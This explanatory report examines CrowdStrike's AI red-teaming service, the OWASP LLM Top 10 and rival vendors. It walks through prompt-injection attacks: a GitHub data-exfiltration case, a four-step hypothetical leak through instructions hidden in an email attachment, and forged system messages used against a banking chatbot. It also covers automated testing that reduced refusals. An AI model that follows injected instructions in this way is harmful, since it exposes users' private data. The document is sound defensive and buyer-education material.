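# CrowdStrike AI Red Team Services: Security Testing of Applications Built on Language Models

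## What the service is and what an engagement contains

CrowdStrike is an American cybersecurity company based in Austin, Texas. Its main product is Falcon, a subscription platform that monitors a customer's computers, cloud systems, user accounts and data for signs of attack. Its consulting arm, CrowdStrike Services, contains break-ins, assesses defences and trains security teams. CrowdStrike says it offers more than 60 consulting services, including AI Red Team Services. In AI red teaming, a client hires consultants to attack an AI system with its owner's permission and report the weaknesses before a criminal uses them. The term can also mean using AI to attack ordinary systems, but in this service the AI is the target.

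The service tests LLM applications. An LLM application is software built around a large language model (LLM), together with the data sources, tools and permissions connected to it. A simple example is a chatbot that answers questions from a company's manuals. An AI agent is an LLM application that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human direction.

### Why these applications need their own tests

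Well-built ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. For example, a programmer can send a command and a customer's surname to a database separately, so that the database treats the surname as data even if someone has typed a command in its place. A language model can't guarantee this separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the customer's question and any documents retrieved to help answer it as the same kind of text. Only its training steers it towards obeying some parts and ignoring others.

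In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by supplying text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as a document or email, so the attacker may not need to use the application. Developers can train a model to resist these attacks and filter its input, but an attack that fails several times may still work on a later attempt. A test that finds no successful attacks is therefore weaker evidence of security than it would be for a database.

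The harm an attack can do depends on what the model can reach. In their post on LLM testing, Urian, Tecliceanu and colleagues (2025) recount a case in which two security researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, placed instructions in a public project on GitHub, the code-hosting site. A model connected to GitHub read the instructions, collected information from its user's private projects and published it. The attack required a combination of access to private data, exposure to an outsider's text, and a way to send information out. Each is an ordinary feature of a useful assistant, so a tester who examined them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

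### The launch in November 2024

CrowdStrike announced the service on 7 November 2024 at its Fal.Con Europe conference in Amsterdam (CrowdStrike, 2024). Both new and existing customers could buy it, according to a company blog post from the same day (CrowdStrike, 2024). The company promised to look for weaknesses using the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (a ranked list of security risks from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project), tailor attack scenarios to each application, and recommend fixes.

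CrowdStrike warned that an application might expose sensitive data. An attacker might also run unauthorised code, most likely through a plugin or another program connected to the model, or manipulate the application into doing something its owner never intended. The company also listed misconfiguration, such as giving a tool wider permissions than it needs.

In the blog post, CrowdStrike went further and wrote that it "ensures comprehensive protection against the latest attack techniques". No test can ensure this, because consultants find only some of the faults, the client repairs only some of those, and attackers keep trying. Runtime protection is software that inspects an AI application's inputs, outputs and actions while it is in use, to block attacks as they arrive. None of the service's listed components includes it.

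### Three components, and the terms behind them

CrowdStrike's data sheet divides the service into penetration testing, adversary emulation and red team / blue team exercises, and describes each in three short bullet points. The company already sold ordinary versions of all three, and its *Professional Services Catalog* (April 2024) sets out their terms at length. The catalog was published seven months before the AI service launched and has no entry for AI red teaming. It shows how the consultants usually work, but clients of the AI service may sign different terms.

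Under the catalog's general terms, the client authorises CrowdStrike to use offensive software and tactics against the client's network. The consultants do not deliberately take systems offline without specific documentation. If they find signs of a real intrusion, they stop all testing. CrowdStrike disclaims responsibility for the cost of any disruption or damage, provided it has complied with its warranties.

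Suppose an online furniture shop has a customer-service assistant that looks up orders, reads help articles and customers' emails, and can issue refunds of up to €100 without human approval. The shop would want to decide early whether the consultants attack the live assistant or a copy, since a successful attack on the live one could pay out real money.

### Penetration testing of AI applications

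A penetration test is a time-limited search for exploitable weaknesses in a defined system. In the AI version, CrowdStrike's testers work through the OWASP list and analyse the points where the model connects to plugins, data sources and other software. The company's service page, *AI Red Team Services*, also lists a search for security misconfigurations. The client receives a detailed report with steps for fixing the weaknesses.

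CrowdStrike's ordinary web application test gives an idea of how an engagement works. The client names a contact, agrees which applications are in scope and provides accounts. *Penetration Testing* describes three phases, in which the testers explore the application, look for vulnerabilities and exploit them to reach sensitive data. They work remotely, with and without a login, and stop once they have shown that they can run code or commands on the server, rather than moving on to the client's other machines. They then deliver a report within ten business days, with an executive summary, an overview of the key findings, detailed findings and recommendations. The client has ten days to comment.

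CrowdStrike excludes code review and API fuzzing from that web test. API fuzzing means sending large amounts of malformed input to the interfaces between programs. Both would be important for an LLM application because the checks that ought to stop a hijacked model from doing damage are often in the code behind those interfaces. CrowdStrike does not state on its pages whether the exclusions also apply to the AI test, so a client would do well to ask.

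At the furniture shop, the testers might open two customer accounts and try to view one account's orders through the other's chat. They would check whether an instruction inside an email could trigger a refund nobody had approved, and whether the payment system enforces the €100 limit itself or relies on the model to do so. The shop would get a list of separate faults and a repair for each.

Part of this work can be automated. *Exposing the Blind Spots*, by CrowdStrike researchers, describes a prototype for automated prompt testing that cut a model's refusal rate from 0.971 to 0.681 in an internal test, and the company says its AI red team has used it. The refusal rate does not measure how often security breaches occur, because a model that stops refusing may still give a useless answer or have no data or tools worth attacking. An attack also may not need to overcome a refusal. A model would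 not normally refuse a request to issue a refund, and at the furniture shop that request could be the whole attack. CrowdStrike adds that the figures do not guarantee performance and may vary with the model and its configuration.

### Adversary emulation

In adversary emulation, the consultants imitate the methods of known attackers to pursue a set goal that matters to the client. The client learns whether a capable attacker could achieve that goal and what would hinder the attempt. The consultants can ignore any fault that does not help them achieve it.

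In the ordinary exercise, the team searches public sources for leaked passwords and tries at least once to trick an employee into giving it access. If that fails, the client grants access, usually that of a standard user, and the exercise continues as though a breach had already happened. The team then tries to gain higher privileges and reach sensitive data. The client's appointed contacts attend the kickoff and status meetings, while the exercise measures its security staff's detection and response.

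Afterwards, the client receives documented proof of how an attacker could get in, a record of the defences that stopped the attack, or both, according to CrowdStrike's *Adversary Emulation Exercise*. It also gets an analysis of its strengths and weaknesses and a meeting with the team. For the AI version, CrowdStrike adds scenarios built around the client's AI infrastructure and recommends ways to prevent data leaks and unauthorised access.

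In the launch post, CrowdStrike wrote that its exercises "mimic the tactics of known threat actors", but it named no group that had attacked an LLM application. The company tracks more than 281 adversaries and has plenty of material on how they enter networks, though this is a poor guide to how they would attack a chatbot. In late 2024 the consultants presumably had to fill some of the gap with published research and their own ideas, which is reasonable but weaker than copying an attacker's documented methods.

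For the furniture shop, the agreed goal might be to obtain a thousand customers' delivery addresses. The team could trick a support employee into revealing a password, use the account to alter a help article, and wait for the assistant to act on the altered text. If that worked, the shop would learn of one complete route by which an outsider could steal the data. A test confined to the assistant would probably have missed two of the failures on that route, the deceived employee and the unreviewed edit, because they lie outside the AI, but the team pursuing this goal might never test the refund limit.

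### Red team / blue team exercises

In this exercise, one team attacks while another practises detecting and responding to the attack. It is closer to training than to inspection, and it shows the client whether its staff would notice an attack in progress and know what to do.

CrowdStrike supplies people for both the attacking (red) team and the defending (blue) team. According to CrowdStrike's *Red Team / Blue Team Exercise Data Sheet*, the blue team consists of incident responders who sit with the client's security staff and use the client's existing tools. The attackers pause after each phase so that the defenders can investigate. According to CrowdStrike's *Red Team / Blue Team Exercise*, the phases run from reconnaissance through delivery and exploitation to command and control (the attacker's remote link to a machine already under attack), and then to operations.

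In the review that follows, the defenders piece together a timeline from the evidence before the attackers disclose everything they did, according to the PDF version of the company's data sheet. The client receives a summary of the vulnerabilities and techniques the attackers used, along with observations from the training and recommendations on its processes and technology.

CrowdStrike seems to have changed this component least for AI. Its AI data sheet describes emulated attacks, the value of regular practice, and the use of Charlotte AI, CrowdStrike's own AI product, to speed up the blue team's investigation. The entry doesn't identify an LLM application as the target. The exercise's usual phases also come from network intrusions, whereas an assistant that obeys a planted email needs no command-and-control link. An exercise centred on AI would have to teach different skills, above all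 how to reconstruct what the model read and did.

The furniture shop's staff would see a run of odd refunds and have to trace the cause. If the shop stores chat transcripts but keeps no record of the emails and articles the assistant read, they won't be able to. Finding this gap in an exercise might well be more useful to the shop than catching the refunds.

### Model tampering and data poisoning

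In the subheading of its launch announcement, CrowdStrike said organisations could now assess their AI security "to defend against model tampering, data poisoning and other AI-based threats". Model tampering is an unauthorised change to the model itself, such as to the file that holds its learned parameters. Data poisoning is the manipulation of the data used to train a model, as the company explained in its blog post. Neither term appears in the data sheet, which mainly lists work on applications and their integrations.

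The gap matters because testing for these threats requires a different kind of access. A poisoned model can behave normally on almost every input and misbehave only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A tester at a chat window could send prompts for weeks without finding that trigger. To have much chance of detecting poisoning, the tester would need the training data, records of where it came from and who could change it, and preferably the model's parameters and a trusted earlier version for comparison. Tampering can be easier to detect, but the tester still needs the model file to compare its digital fingerprint with that of a known good copy.

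A company that rents its model from an outside provider normally doesn't have the model file or the original training data to give testers. If it has trained the model further on its own examples, it can at least let them inspect those examples. Without such access, testers can report at most that the prompts they tried showed no sign of poisoning.

The claim can be read more generously, because some people also use "poisoning" for text planted in documents that an application consults while running, and an examination of data sources could find that. In the same announcement, CrowdStrike mentioned Falcon software for cloud security and data protection, so part of the claim may rest on products that it sells separately. The company later announced a different assessment, in August 2025, that uses its AI Model Scanning software. Still, the claim about tampering and training data goes beyond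 the work listed in the published description of the red team service, so a buyer with that worry should get the necessary access and checks written into the scope.

### What CrowdStrike has not made public

CrowdStrike's pages do not give the price, duration or team size of an AI red team engagement, or the number of engagements the company has completed. They also include no sample report. In August 2026, the service page still listed the same three components. On its AI services page, CrowdStrike now describes simulated attacks on copilots and AI agents as well as LLMs. The web page for the data sheet is now titled *AI Security Testing Services*, although its text still uses the old name.

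CrowdStrike's other exercises are only a loose guide to how long an AI engagement might take. The company's *Red Team / Blue Team Exercise for Cloud* describes a week-long engagement, while a long-running form of adversary emulation in the 2024 catalog typically takes four to eleven months. An AI engagement could fall almost anywhere in that range, depending on the component and the size of the system.

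The buying terms give some further indication of the smallest likely purchase. Under the 2024 catalog, clients paid in advance for a block of hours, with a minimum of 110 to 480 depending on the tier. Each request normally used at least 40 hours, report writing counted against the block, and unused hours expired after a year. In March 2026, CrowdStrike introduced another arrangement, Flex for Services, in which clients draw on a services allowance separate from any Falcon subscription (CrowdStrike, 2026). CrowdStrike (2026) lists red teaming among the work it covers.

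An introductory offer gives qualifying new clients 200 hours, 160 for incident response and 40 for proactive work, with no up-front initiation cost. If AI red teaming counts as proactive work and the old minimum still applies, those 40 hours would cover one minimum-size engagement, including the report. CrowdStrike published no hourly price with the offer.

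## Testing against the OWASP list of risks

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is the only public standard CrowdStrike names for its AI penetration tests, so their value depends partly on what the list contains and how the testers use it. OWASP, a nonprofit best known for an older list of ten risks in web applications, released the first LLM list in August 2023.

### Who writes the list and how they rank the risks

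OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which writes the list, has more than 600 contributors in 18 countries, according to IEEE's *Securing the LLM Stack*. OWASP (2026) announced that Palo Alto Networks contributed to the 2026 edition and that F5 and WitnessAI are among the project's sponsors. These companies sell protection against the listed risks, though that is no reason to doubt that the risks are real.

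The early editions ranked risks by practitioners' judgement. In 2026, the project checked the practitioners' vote against recorded incidents. ReversingLabs reports that it collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one year of imperfect data to outweigh the practitioners' judgement.

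Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but on incidents alone it would have fallen outside the top ten. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, says teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners had overrated the risk. The vote gets some support from Microsoft (2025), which says indirect prompt injection is one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to the company. However, those reports show which attacks are possible and don't measure how often criminals use them.

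Misinformation, meaning false but believable output, came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, and ended up seventh. A risk's rank is therefore a poor guide to how likely that risk is to harm a particular application.

### How the editions differ

When CrowdStrike launched its service, version 1.1 of the list was current. OWASP released the 2025 edition eleven days later, according to the revision history in OWASP (2024). The OWASP (2026) download page dates the next edition to 3 August 2026.

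| Rank | Version 1.1 (October 2023) | 2025 edition (November 2024) | 2026 edition (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| 3 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| 4 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
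| 5 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| 6 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| 7 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| 8 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| 9 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
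| 10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

The 2025 edition added two entries, on leaks of the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) and on vectors and embeddings (the numerical representations that many applications use to find relevant documents). It dropped the separate entries for model theft and insecure plugin design, though the entry on unbounded consumption now includes copying a model by querying it heavily.

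The 2026 edition of the list kept the same ten categories but reordered eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. OWASP renamed the system prompt leakage category and widened it to cover other material hidden from the user, such as descriptions of the model's tools.

The same number can refer to different risks in different editions of the list, so a developer reading a report that omits the edition could turn to the wrong page. For example, LLM06 refers to leaked information in version 1.1, excessive agency in the 2025 edition and runaway use of computing resources in the 2026 edition.

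### Which edition CrowdStrike uses

CrowdStrike has not said which edition of the OWASP list it uses. Its launch announcement and data sheet don't specify one, and on the current service page CrowdStrike promises only tests against the "Top Ten". The data sheet makes clear that this is the list for LLMs, although the phrase alone could also mean the list for web applications.

CrowdStrike's educational pages appear to follow different editions of the list. In July 2026, the company's explainer on the list still went through version 1.1 entry by entry. But *Data Leakage*, a CrowdStrike blog post that predates the 2026 edition, ranks sensitive information disclosure second, which fits the 2025 edition and not version 1.1. The consultants may well work from a newer edition than the one in the explainer. A client can settle this by having the edition written into the scope.

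### What testers look for under the main entries

To test for prompt injection, a tester lists where the model reads outside text, including emails, help articles and uploaded files, then plants harmless instructions there and checks whether the model follows them. In the 2026 edition, OWASP extended its prompt injection entry to instructions hidden in images or audio and to those an application saves in its memory, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Saved instructions can affect later conversations, so the tester also needs to check again in a new session.

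Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that people once wrongly expected careful programming to prevent most prompt injection, as it does the similar attack on databases. OWASP now advises developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

Sensitive information disclosure means the application gives data to someone who has no right to it. The model may have memorised the data in training, or the application may have fetched it at the wrong moment. CrowdStrike describes a common design in which software splits documents into searchable pieces and loses the record of who may read them. The model then receives text its user should not see and can't detect the error.

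A tester signs in as an ordinary user, asks for other people's data and compares the answers with what that user may see. The tester also checks the logs, which often hold sensitive text in readable form. The quickest fix is to tell the model in its system prompt what to keep secret, but OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* warns that the model may not follow the instruction and that attackers can bypass it. Checking the user's rights before fetching a document is safer, because the forbidden text never reaches the model. Developers can also mask details that the task doesn't require.

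An application has excessive agency when it can take harmful actions that its job doesn't require. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces this to unnecessary functions, excessive permissions or too much autonomy. For example, a tool meant to read one person's files might connect through an account that can open everyone's. A tester can find much of this by comparing the tools and accounts with the work they are supposed to do, without attacking anything. An attack then shows the client how much damage the excess could cause.

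Most of the fixes are familiar. Developers can remove unused tools, limit what each tool's account can access, run requests with the user's own permissions and require human approval for serious actions. They can also have the receiving system check whether an action is allowed, instead of relying on the model.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, argued in the same ReversingLabs article that such limits make an AI system worse at finding and closing its own security gaps. That may matter for an agent that maintains software, but the case for narrow permissions is much stronger for a customer-service assistant, which does not have that job.

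### A leak at the furniture shop

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant also answers customers' emails. An attacker complains about a damaged table and attaches a document containing concealed instructions. Customer records could then leak in four steps:

1. The assistant opens the document to deal with the complaint, and the model takes the concealed instructions as part of its task.
2. The model asks the order-lookup tool for other customers' orders.
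3. The tool connects to the database through an account that can read every order, so the database returns them.
4. The assistant copies names and delivery addresses into its reply and sends it to the attacker. Nobody has set up a check on outgoing messages.

Only the first step depends on fooling the model in a way developers can't reliably prevent. Giving the database account too much access and leaving the reply unchecked are ordinary design errors.

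OWASP gives a similar example, in which an assistant that summarises emails can also send them, though it doesn't need to. A hostile email makes it search the inbox and forward what it finds. That developer could remove the sending function, but the shop's assistant needs to reply to customers, so the shop would do better to repair the lookup tool.

The tool should take the customer's identity from a verified login, with no way for the model to change it. A hijacked model could then retrieve only the attacker's own orders. An email address would be poor proof of identity, because a sender can forge it. The shop might also block replies containing another customer's details and cap the number of lookups in each conversation, although a cap would only make the leak smaller.

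How the testers report the leak affects what the shop repairs. If they write only that the model obeyed an attachment, the shop may buy a better filter and leave the database account as it is. Under the 2025 edition of the OWASP list, the same leak involves prompt injection, disclosure and excessive agency. If the testers report these as three separate findings, each with its own severity score, the shop could miss that one change to the lookup tool would stop the leak.

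### From "tested" to "secure"

In its data sheet, CrowdStrike promises "extensive testing" against the list to "ensure AI integrations are secure" from the vulnerabilities it identifies. The broader argument, that an application tested against the Top 10 is therefore secure, needs four premises:

1. The list covers every serious risk to the application.
2. The testers examined each risk thoroughly enough to find any weakness.
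3. The client successfully repaired everything they found.
4. The application has not changed since in a way that matters.

A list of ten risks chosen for a whole industry can't cover every risk in one company's system. OWASP's version 1.1 entry on disclosure, *LLM06*, for example, assumes that the developer has separately handled matters such as securing the infrastructure and isolating the software. At the furniture shop, a tester could cover all ten headings and still miss the case of the deceived support employee.

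Testing an application against the OWASP list doesn't show that the testing was thorough, because the list doesn't set out a test procedure. Its entries describe risks, attack scenarios and fixes, but they don't specify how many attempts to make, what access a tester needs or what result counts as a pass. One firm might type ten prompts into a chat window while another spends a week planting documents in every data source, and both could say they had tested for prompt injection.

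Respan (2026), a seller of testing software, notes that OWASP publishes separate guides to testing methods, the AI Testing Guide and the GenAI Red Teaming Guide. CrowdStrike mentions neither guide in its launch material or on its service page. Respan also recommends sorting the categories by the access needed to test them and reporting as untested any that the testers could not reach. This is sensible for any vendor's test, because a blank result for data poisoning can easily look like a pass.

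Repairs can fail, and CrowdStrike's AI data sheet promises recommendations but doesn't mention a retest. Even a successful repair covers only the application as it was that week. The model's provider may later release an update, or the shop may connect a new tool. An employee who edits a help article also changes the model's input, even though the software stays the same.

Probably the best reason to use the OWASP Top 10 is that it gives clients, developers and auditors common terms. Without them, each consultancy could define AI security in whatever way suited its own tests. With a shared list, a client can see that one proposal omits the supply chain, or compare this year's report with last year's. This supports a more modest claim than the one in the data sheet. To compare results as well as headings, the client also needs to know the edition, the number and type of attempts, and the access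 the testers had.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts to hijack the furniture shop's assistant and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability *p*, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If *p* were 1%, this would come to about 0.05, so a clean result would occur about one time in twenty, and less often at any higher rate. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1%. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero.

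If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once. Even 30 attempts would give the attacker about a 26% chance. An attacker can easily send 300 emails, and a single success might expose the whole customer database.

More testing lowers the limit on the attack success rate, but slowly. It takes about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring the limit down to 0.1%, and an attacker who made 3,000 attempts at that rate would again have about a 95% chance of getting through. The attacker can also keep trying after the testers' fixed budget runs out.

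The assumptions also favor the defender. Three hundred prompts may be variations on a few ideas, which would provide much less evidence than 300 independent attempts. The 1% limit also applies only to the mix of attacks the testers tried. An adaptive attacker changes method after each failure, so the chance of success can rise as the attack goes on. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, writes that attackers increasingly map an application's tools and safeguards before attacking. A system that resisted all 300 prompts might still fail half the time against a new technique that the test did not include.

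A check outside the model is more reliable. If the database enforces the rule that customers can retrieve only their own orders, rewording the attack won't change which orders it returns. The rule may contain a bug, but testers can inspect it and try to break it by ordinary methods. For the shop, evidence that this check works would be more useful than another few hundred failed attack prompts.

### MITRE ATLAS, NIST and the list for agents

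Several other frameworks cover topics that the Top 10 does not. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 edition maps its ten risks to nine of these frameworks, which helps a client translate a finding into another framework's terms. The mapping does not mean that a test against the Top 10 also covers the other nine frameworks.

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS arranges these by stage of attack, while OWASP's list groups risks by type. This makes ATLAS especially useful for planning an adversary emulation, in which the team needs a realistic route to a goal.

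CrowdStrike's *Securing AI* describes the company's partnership with MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense on the Secure AI project, which studied vulnerabilities and new attacks on AI-enabled systems and contributed to an expansion of MITRE's published material. However, CrowdStrike does not claim in its launch material or on its service page to test clients' applications against MITRE's ATLAS. Its participation in the research is evidence of relevant knowledge, but a client can't infer from it which techniques the consultants will try.

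The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps an organisation decide who is responsible for AI risks, how to measure them and what to do about them. A companion document, NIST AI 600-1, applies the framework to generative AI. The furniture shop could use this guidance to decide who may approve a new tool for the assistant and when a change calls for another test. In its explainer, CrowdStrike mentions the framework as a governance standard that should fit alongside OWASP's work, but it does not present the red team service as a test against NIST's guidance.

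OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, is the closest companion to the LLM list. It covers AI agents that use tools, keep memories between sessions and trigger further actions, with risks such as an attacker changing an agent's goal. OWASP distinguishes between a model that is one component of an application and a model that acts on its own, and recommends using both lists for systems near the boundary. The furniture shop's assistant is such a system because it can issue refunds without approval.

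CrowdStrike now advertises simulated attacks on AI agents, but it doesn't claim on its red team service page or data sheet to test against OWASP's agent list. The tests in its newer AI Systems Security Assessment aren't clearly based on a public list either. For that service, CrowdStrike (2025) cites "internal benchmarking tools" that imitate attackers' tactics. These may be more demanding than the OWASP categories, but a client can't compare them with another firm's tests unless CrowdStrike explains what they measure.

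## How it compares with other AI red-teaming services

Buyers will struggle to tell from company descriptions whether CrowdStrike and a competitor sell the same service, because providers use the name "AI red teaming" for both consulting engagements and automated platforms. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026), many buyers can't tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions.

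### Consultants, crowds and software

CrowdStrike offers AI red teaming as a consulting service, as do Google's Mandiant, LevelBlue's SpiderLabs team and NetSPI. In this kind of service, a small team tests one client's application for a limited time. The team can question the developers, read the design documents and change its plan when it notices something odd, so it has a good chance of finding a fault that exists only in that application. But skilled testers are expensive, and they can make only so many attempts.

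Synack instead gives clients access to more than 1,500 vetted outside researchers and passes on their findings in real time through its online platform. A crowd should bring a wider range of ideas than a team of three, but outsiders often start with less knowledge of the system and may not reach the systems behind the chat window. In *Unmasking Harmful Content in a Healthcare Chatbot*, Wallace, one of Synack's outside researchers, describes getting a healthcare company's chatbot to produce harmful content but finding no route to customer data. Wallace reported the harmful content as a risk to the client's reputation.

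Automated tools can repeat their tests whenever the application changes, and they can make far more attempts than people can. According to TELUS Digital's *First patient-facing healthcare chatbot achieves production-ready security*, automated testing of a regional health authority's support chatbot took eight days, ran 35,000 attack sessions and found 129 vulnerabilities. The vendor is describing its own work, and the count doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities would have mattered.

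Testing software looks only for problems that someone chose in advance. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the example of a tool that tries to trick an office assistant into emailing confidential information. Passing this test would be little evidence of whether the assistant might destroy files on its own while helping an honest employee. Agents are particularly hard to test this way. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, Microsoft's testing tool PyRIT is good at running and logging long adversarial conversations, but is limited in tracking an agent's state and analysing its behaviour over long tasks.

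CrowdStrike also plans to sell software of this kind. On 2 November 2026 it announced an agreement to buy Dreadnode, whose platform runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents, according to *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026). The platform also ranks problems by severity and maps them to standards such as the OWASP LLM Top 10. CrowdStrike expects to complete the purchase and release the product in the quarter ending in January 2027.

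NetSPI and Synack combined two of these types of service when they completed a merger on 5 October 2026, according to Synack. The new company has more than 350 in-house testers as well as crowdsourced ones. Existing customers keep their platforms and contacts, so the two services can still be compared separately.

### The rivals on their own documents

The table uses the companies' own descriptions: CrowdStrike's launch and service pages, Mandiant's service page, LevelBlue's *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems*, NetSPI's *AI / LLM Penetration Testing* and Synack's material on testing LLMs. "Not stated" means the information isn't in those documents, though a salesperson may well be able to provide it.

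| | CrowdStrike | Mandiant | LevelBlue | NetSPI | Synack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | LLM applications, copilots, agents | Models in production, applications that rely on AI | LLM applications, agents, other machine-learning systems | Web applications with AI, clients' own models | Deployed LLMs, including chatbots |
| Access required | Not stated for AI tests | Not stated | Design diagrams, test accounts, staging copy, system prompts where available | Interviews, review of pipeline and configuration for custom tests | The deployed application |
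| Frameworks cited | OWASP LLM Top 10 | Google's Secure AI Framework, NIST's AI framework, Mandiant's own Top 10 | Three OWASP AI lists, MITRE ATLAS, NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 | NetSPI's own methodology | OWASP |
| Automation | Prototype for prompt testing; Dreadnode to follow | Not stated | Prepared library of attacks | Continuous testing, with people confirming risks | Automated content checks, AI testing alongside people |
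| Deliverables | Report with repair steps | Hardening recommendations | Findings by component, or an account of the attack and detection gaps | Findings and fixes on a platform, trend data | Findings in real time on a platform |
| Published findings | Internal test of the prototype | Banking chatbot and other unnamed systems | None in its description of methods | Attack on a chatbot built for demonstration | Healthcare chatbot |

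The differences in access matter more than how many frameworks each service lists. In its customised tests, NetSPI reviews where a model's training data came from and how the client checked and cleaned it. It also tries to copy the model or extract information from it. A client worried about data poisoning would find the relevant work in NetSPI's description but not in CrowdStrike's.

NetSPI also quotes a customer, security engineer Daniel Moore, who reports that the AI assessment was part of about 70 product tests over two years. This shows that at least one customer used NetSPI repeatedly, but it doesn't measure the quality of the tests. CrowdStrike publishes no comparable figure.

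The published findings are weak evidence for choosing between the firms. In NetSPI's *Exploiting a Generative AI Chatbot*, the testers take control of the server behind a chatbot that NetSPI had built with common vulnerabilities. The exercise illustrates the possible damage but can't show how well the testers would search an unfamiliar system.

### Architecture-led and threat-led tests

LevelBlue gives the clearest explanation of the choice between architecture-led and threat-led tests. In an architecture-led test, the testers use the system's design to work out the likely threats to each component, then attack the points where untrusted material can reach something valuable. In a threat-led test, they start with an attacker's goal and chain several steps to reach it, and the client can find out whether its security staff notice the attack.

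CrowdStrike's penetration test corresponds to LevelBlue's architecture-led assessment, since it examines integration points and produces a list of repairs, though CrowdStrike doesn't mention a threat-modelling stage. Its adversary emulation is threat-led. The red team / blue team exercise provides training in detection and response, which LevelBlue checks as one part of its threat-led assessment.

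LevelBlue recommends that a new system have the architecture-led test first, then the threat-led one after the client has repaired the basic faults. That order seems right for the furniture shop. If the order-lookup tool can read every customer's record, a design review could find the problem in a morning, and the shop would waste money on an elaborate emulation that exploited the same fault. For the later exercise, LevelBlue asks clients to agree on a budget for queries, procedures for undoing changes and limits on what an agent may do. The shop should want all of these from CrowdStrike before anyone triggers refunds.

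LevelBlue also criticises testers who work through known categories without understanding the system, and those who show off a clever jailbreak without proving that it leads to meaningful harm. CrowdStrike describes its penetration test largely in terms of the OWASP list, so a client should check that the testers will also study the application.

### Mandiant's banking chatbot

Mandiant has published the most informative case of the five. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes tests on a pre-production banking chatbot that could make changes to accounts. The chatbot relied heavily on the earlier conversation to interpret each request. The record of that conversation was sent back to the server from the user's side, where the user could edit it.

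The testers found two routes in, one through an exposed interface and one through the model. The interface allowed SQL injection (a database command typed in place of ordinary data), which gave them control of the database server. To exploit the model, they added false messages to the conversation record and made them look like instructions from the system itself. The model followed these messages instead of its main instructions and let the testers make unauthorised account changes.

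Both weaknesses arose because the bank's software accepted input it should have checked. Daniels and Muneer recommend cryptographically signing the conversation record so that the server can detect any alteration, and discarding system-level messages that arrive from the user's side. They also advise developers to scan all the software around the model for known flaws, send the application's logs to a central monitoring system, and protect the whole pipeline rather than rely on the system prompt.

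A tool that only typed prompts into the chat window would probably have missed both routes, so the case supports using human testers who look at the whole application. It doesn't show that Mandiant's testers are better than CrowdStrike's, because Mandiant chose which case to publish and another competent team might have found the same flaws.

The case also fits a wider pattern. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which covers the company's work in 2025, reports that security leaders often worried about complex, theoretical risks while the real vulnerabilities came from basic implementation flaws. One client's leaders wanted protection against model theft and poisoned training data, although their application called an outside company's model and so had no model to steal or training data to poison. In other tests, Mandiant's consultants retrieved records from order systems through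 interfaces such as a chatbot's order-number lookup, a feature much like the furniture shop's.

### How far knowledge of attackers helps

CrowdStrike's claimed advantage is its intelligence on real attackers. Its data sheet connects its consulting to "adversary-focused cyber threat intelligence". This should help the consultants choose realistic goals, because they will know which stolen data criminals sell, how intruders usually steal passwords and what they do next. They can also train defenders to recognise the signs of an intrusion.

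Threat intelligence helps much less with a weakness specific to one application. No file on a criminal group would reveal that the furniture shop's lookup tool uses an account with too much access, or that a bank's server accepts an edited conversation. Testers find such faults by examining the application. Intelligence may keep clients from spending money on imaginary threats, but in Mandiant's example a look at the system's design was enough to rule out model theft.

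Much of the published intelligence also concerns attackers who use AI rather than attacks on LLM applications. On its service page, CrowdStrike cites an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025, but this figure doesn't measure how often anyone attacks an LLM application. Mandiant's review of the same year describes attackers who used AI to write malware, research targets and deceive people.

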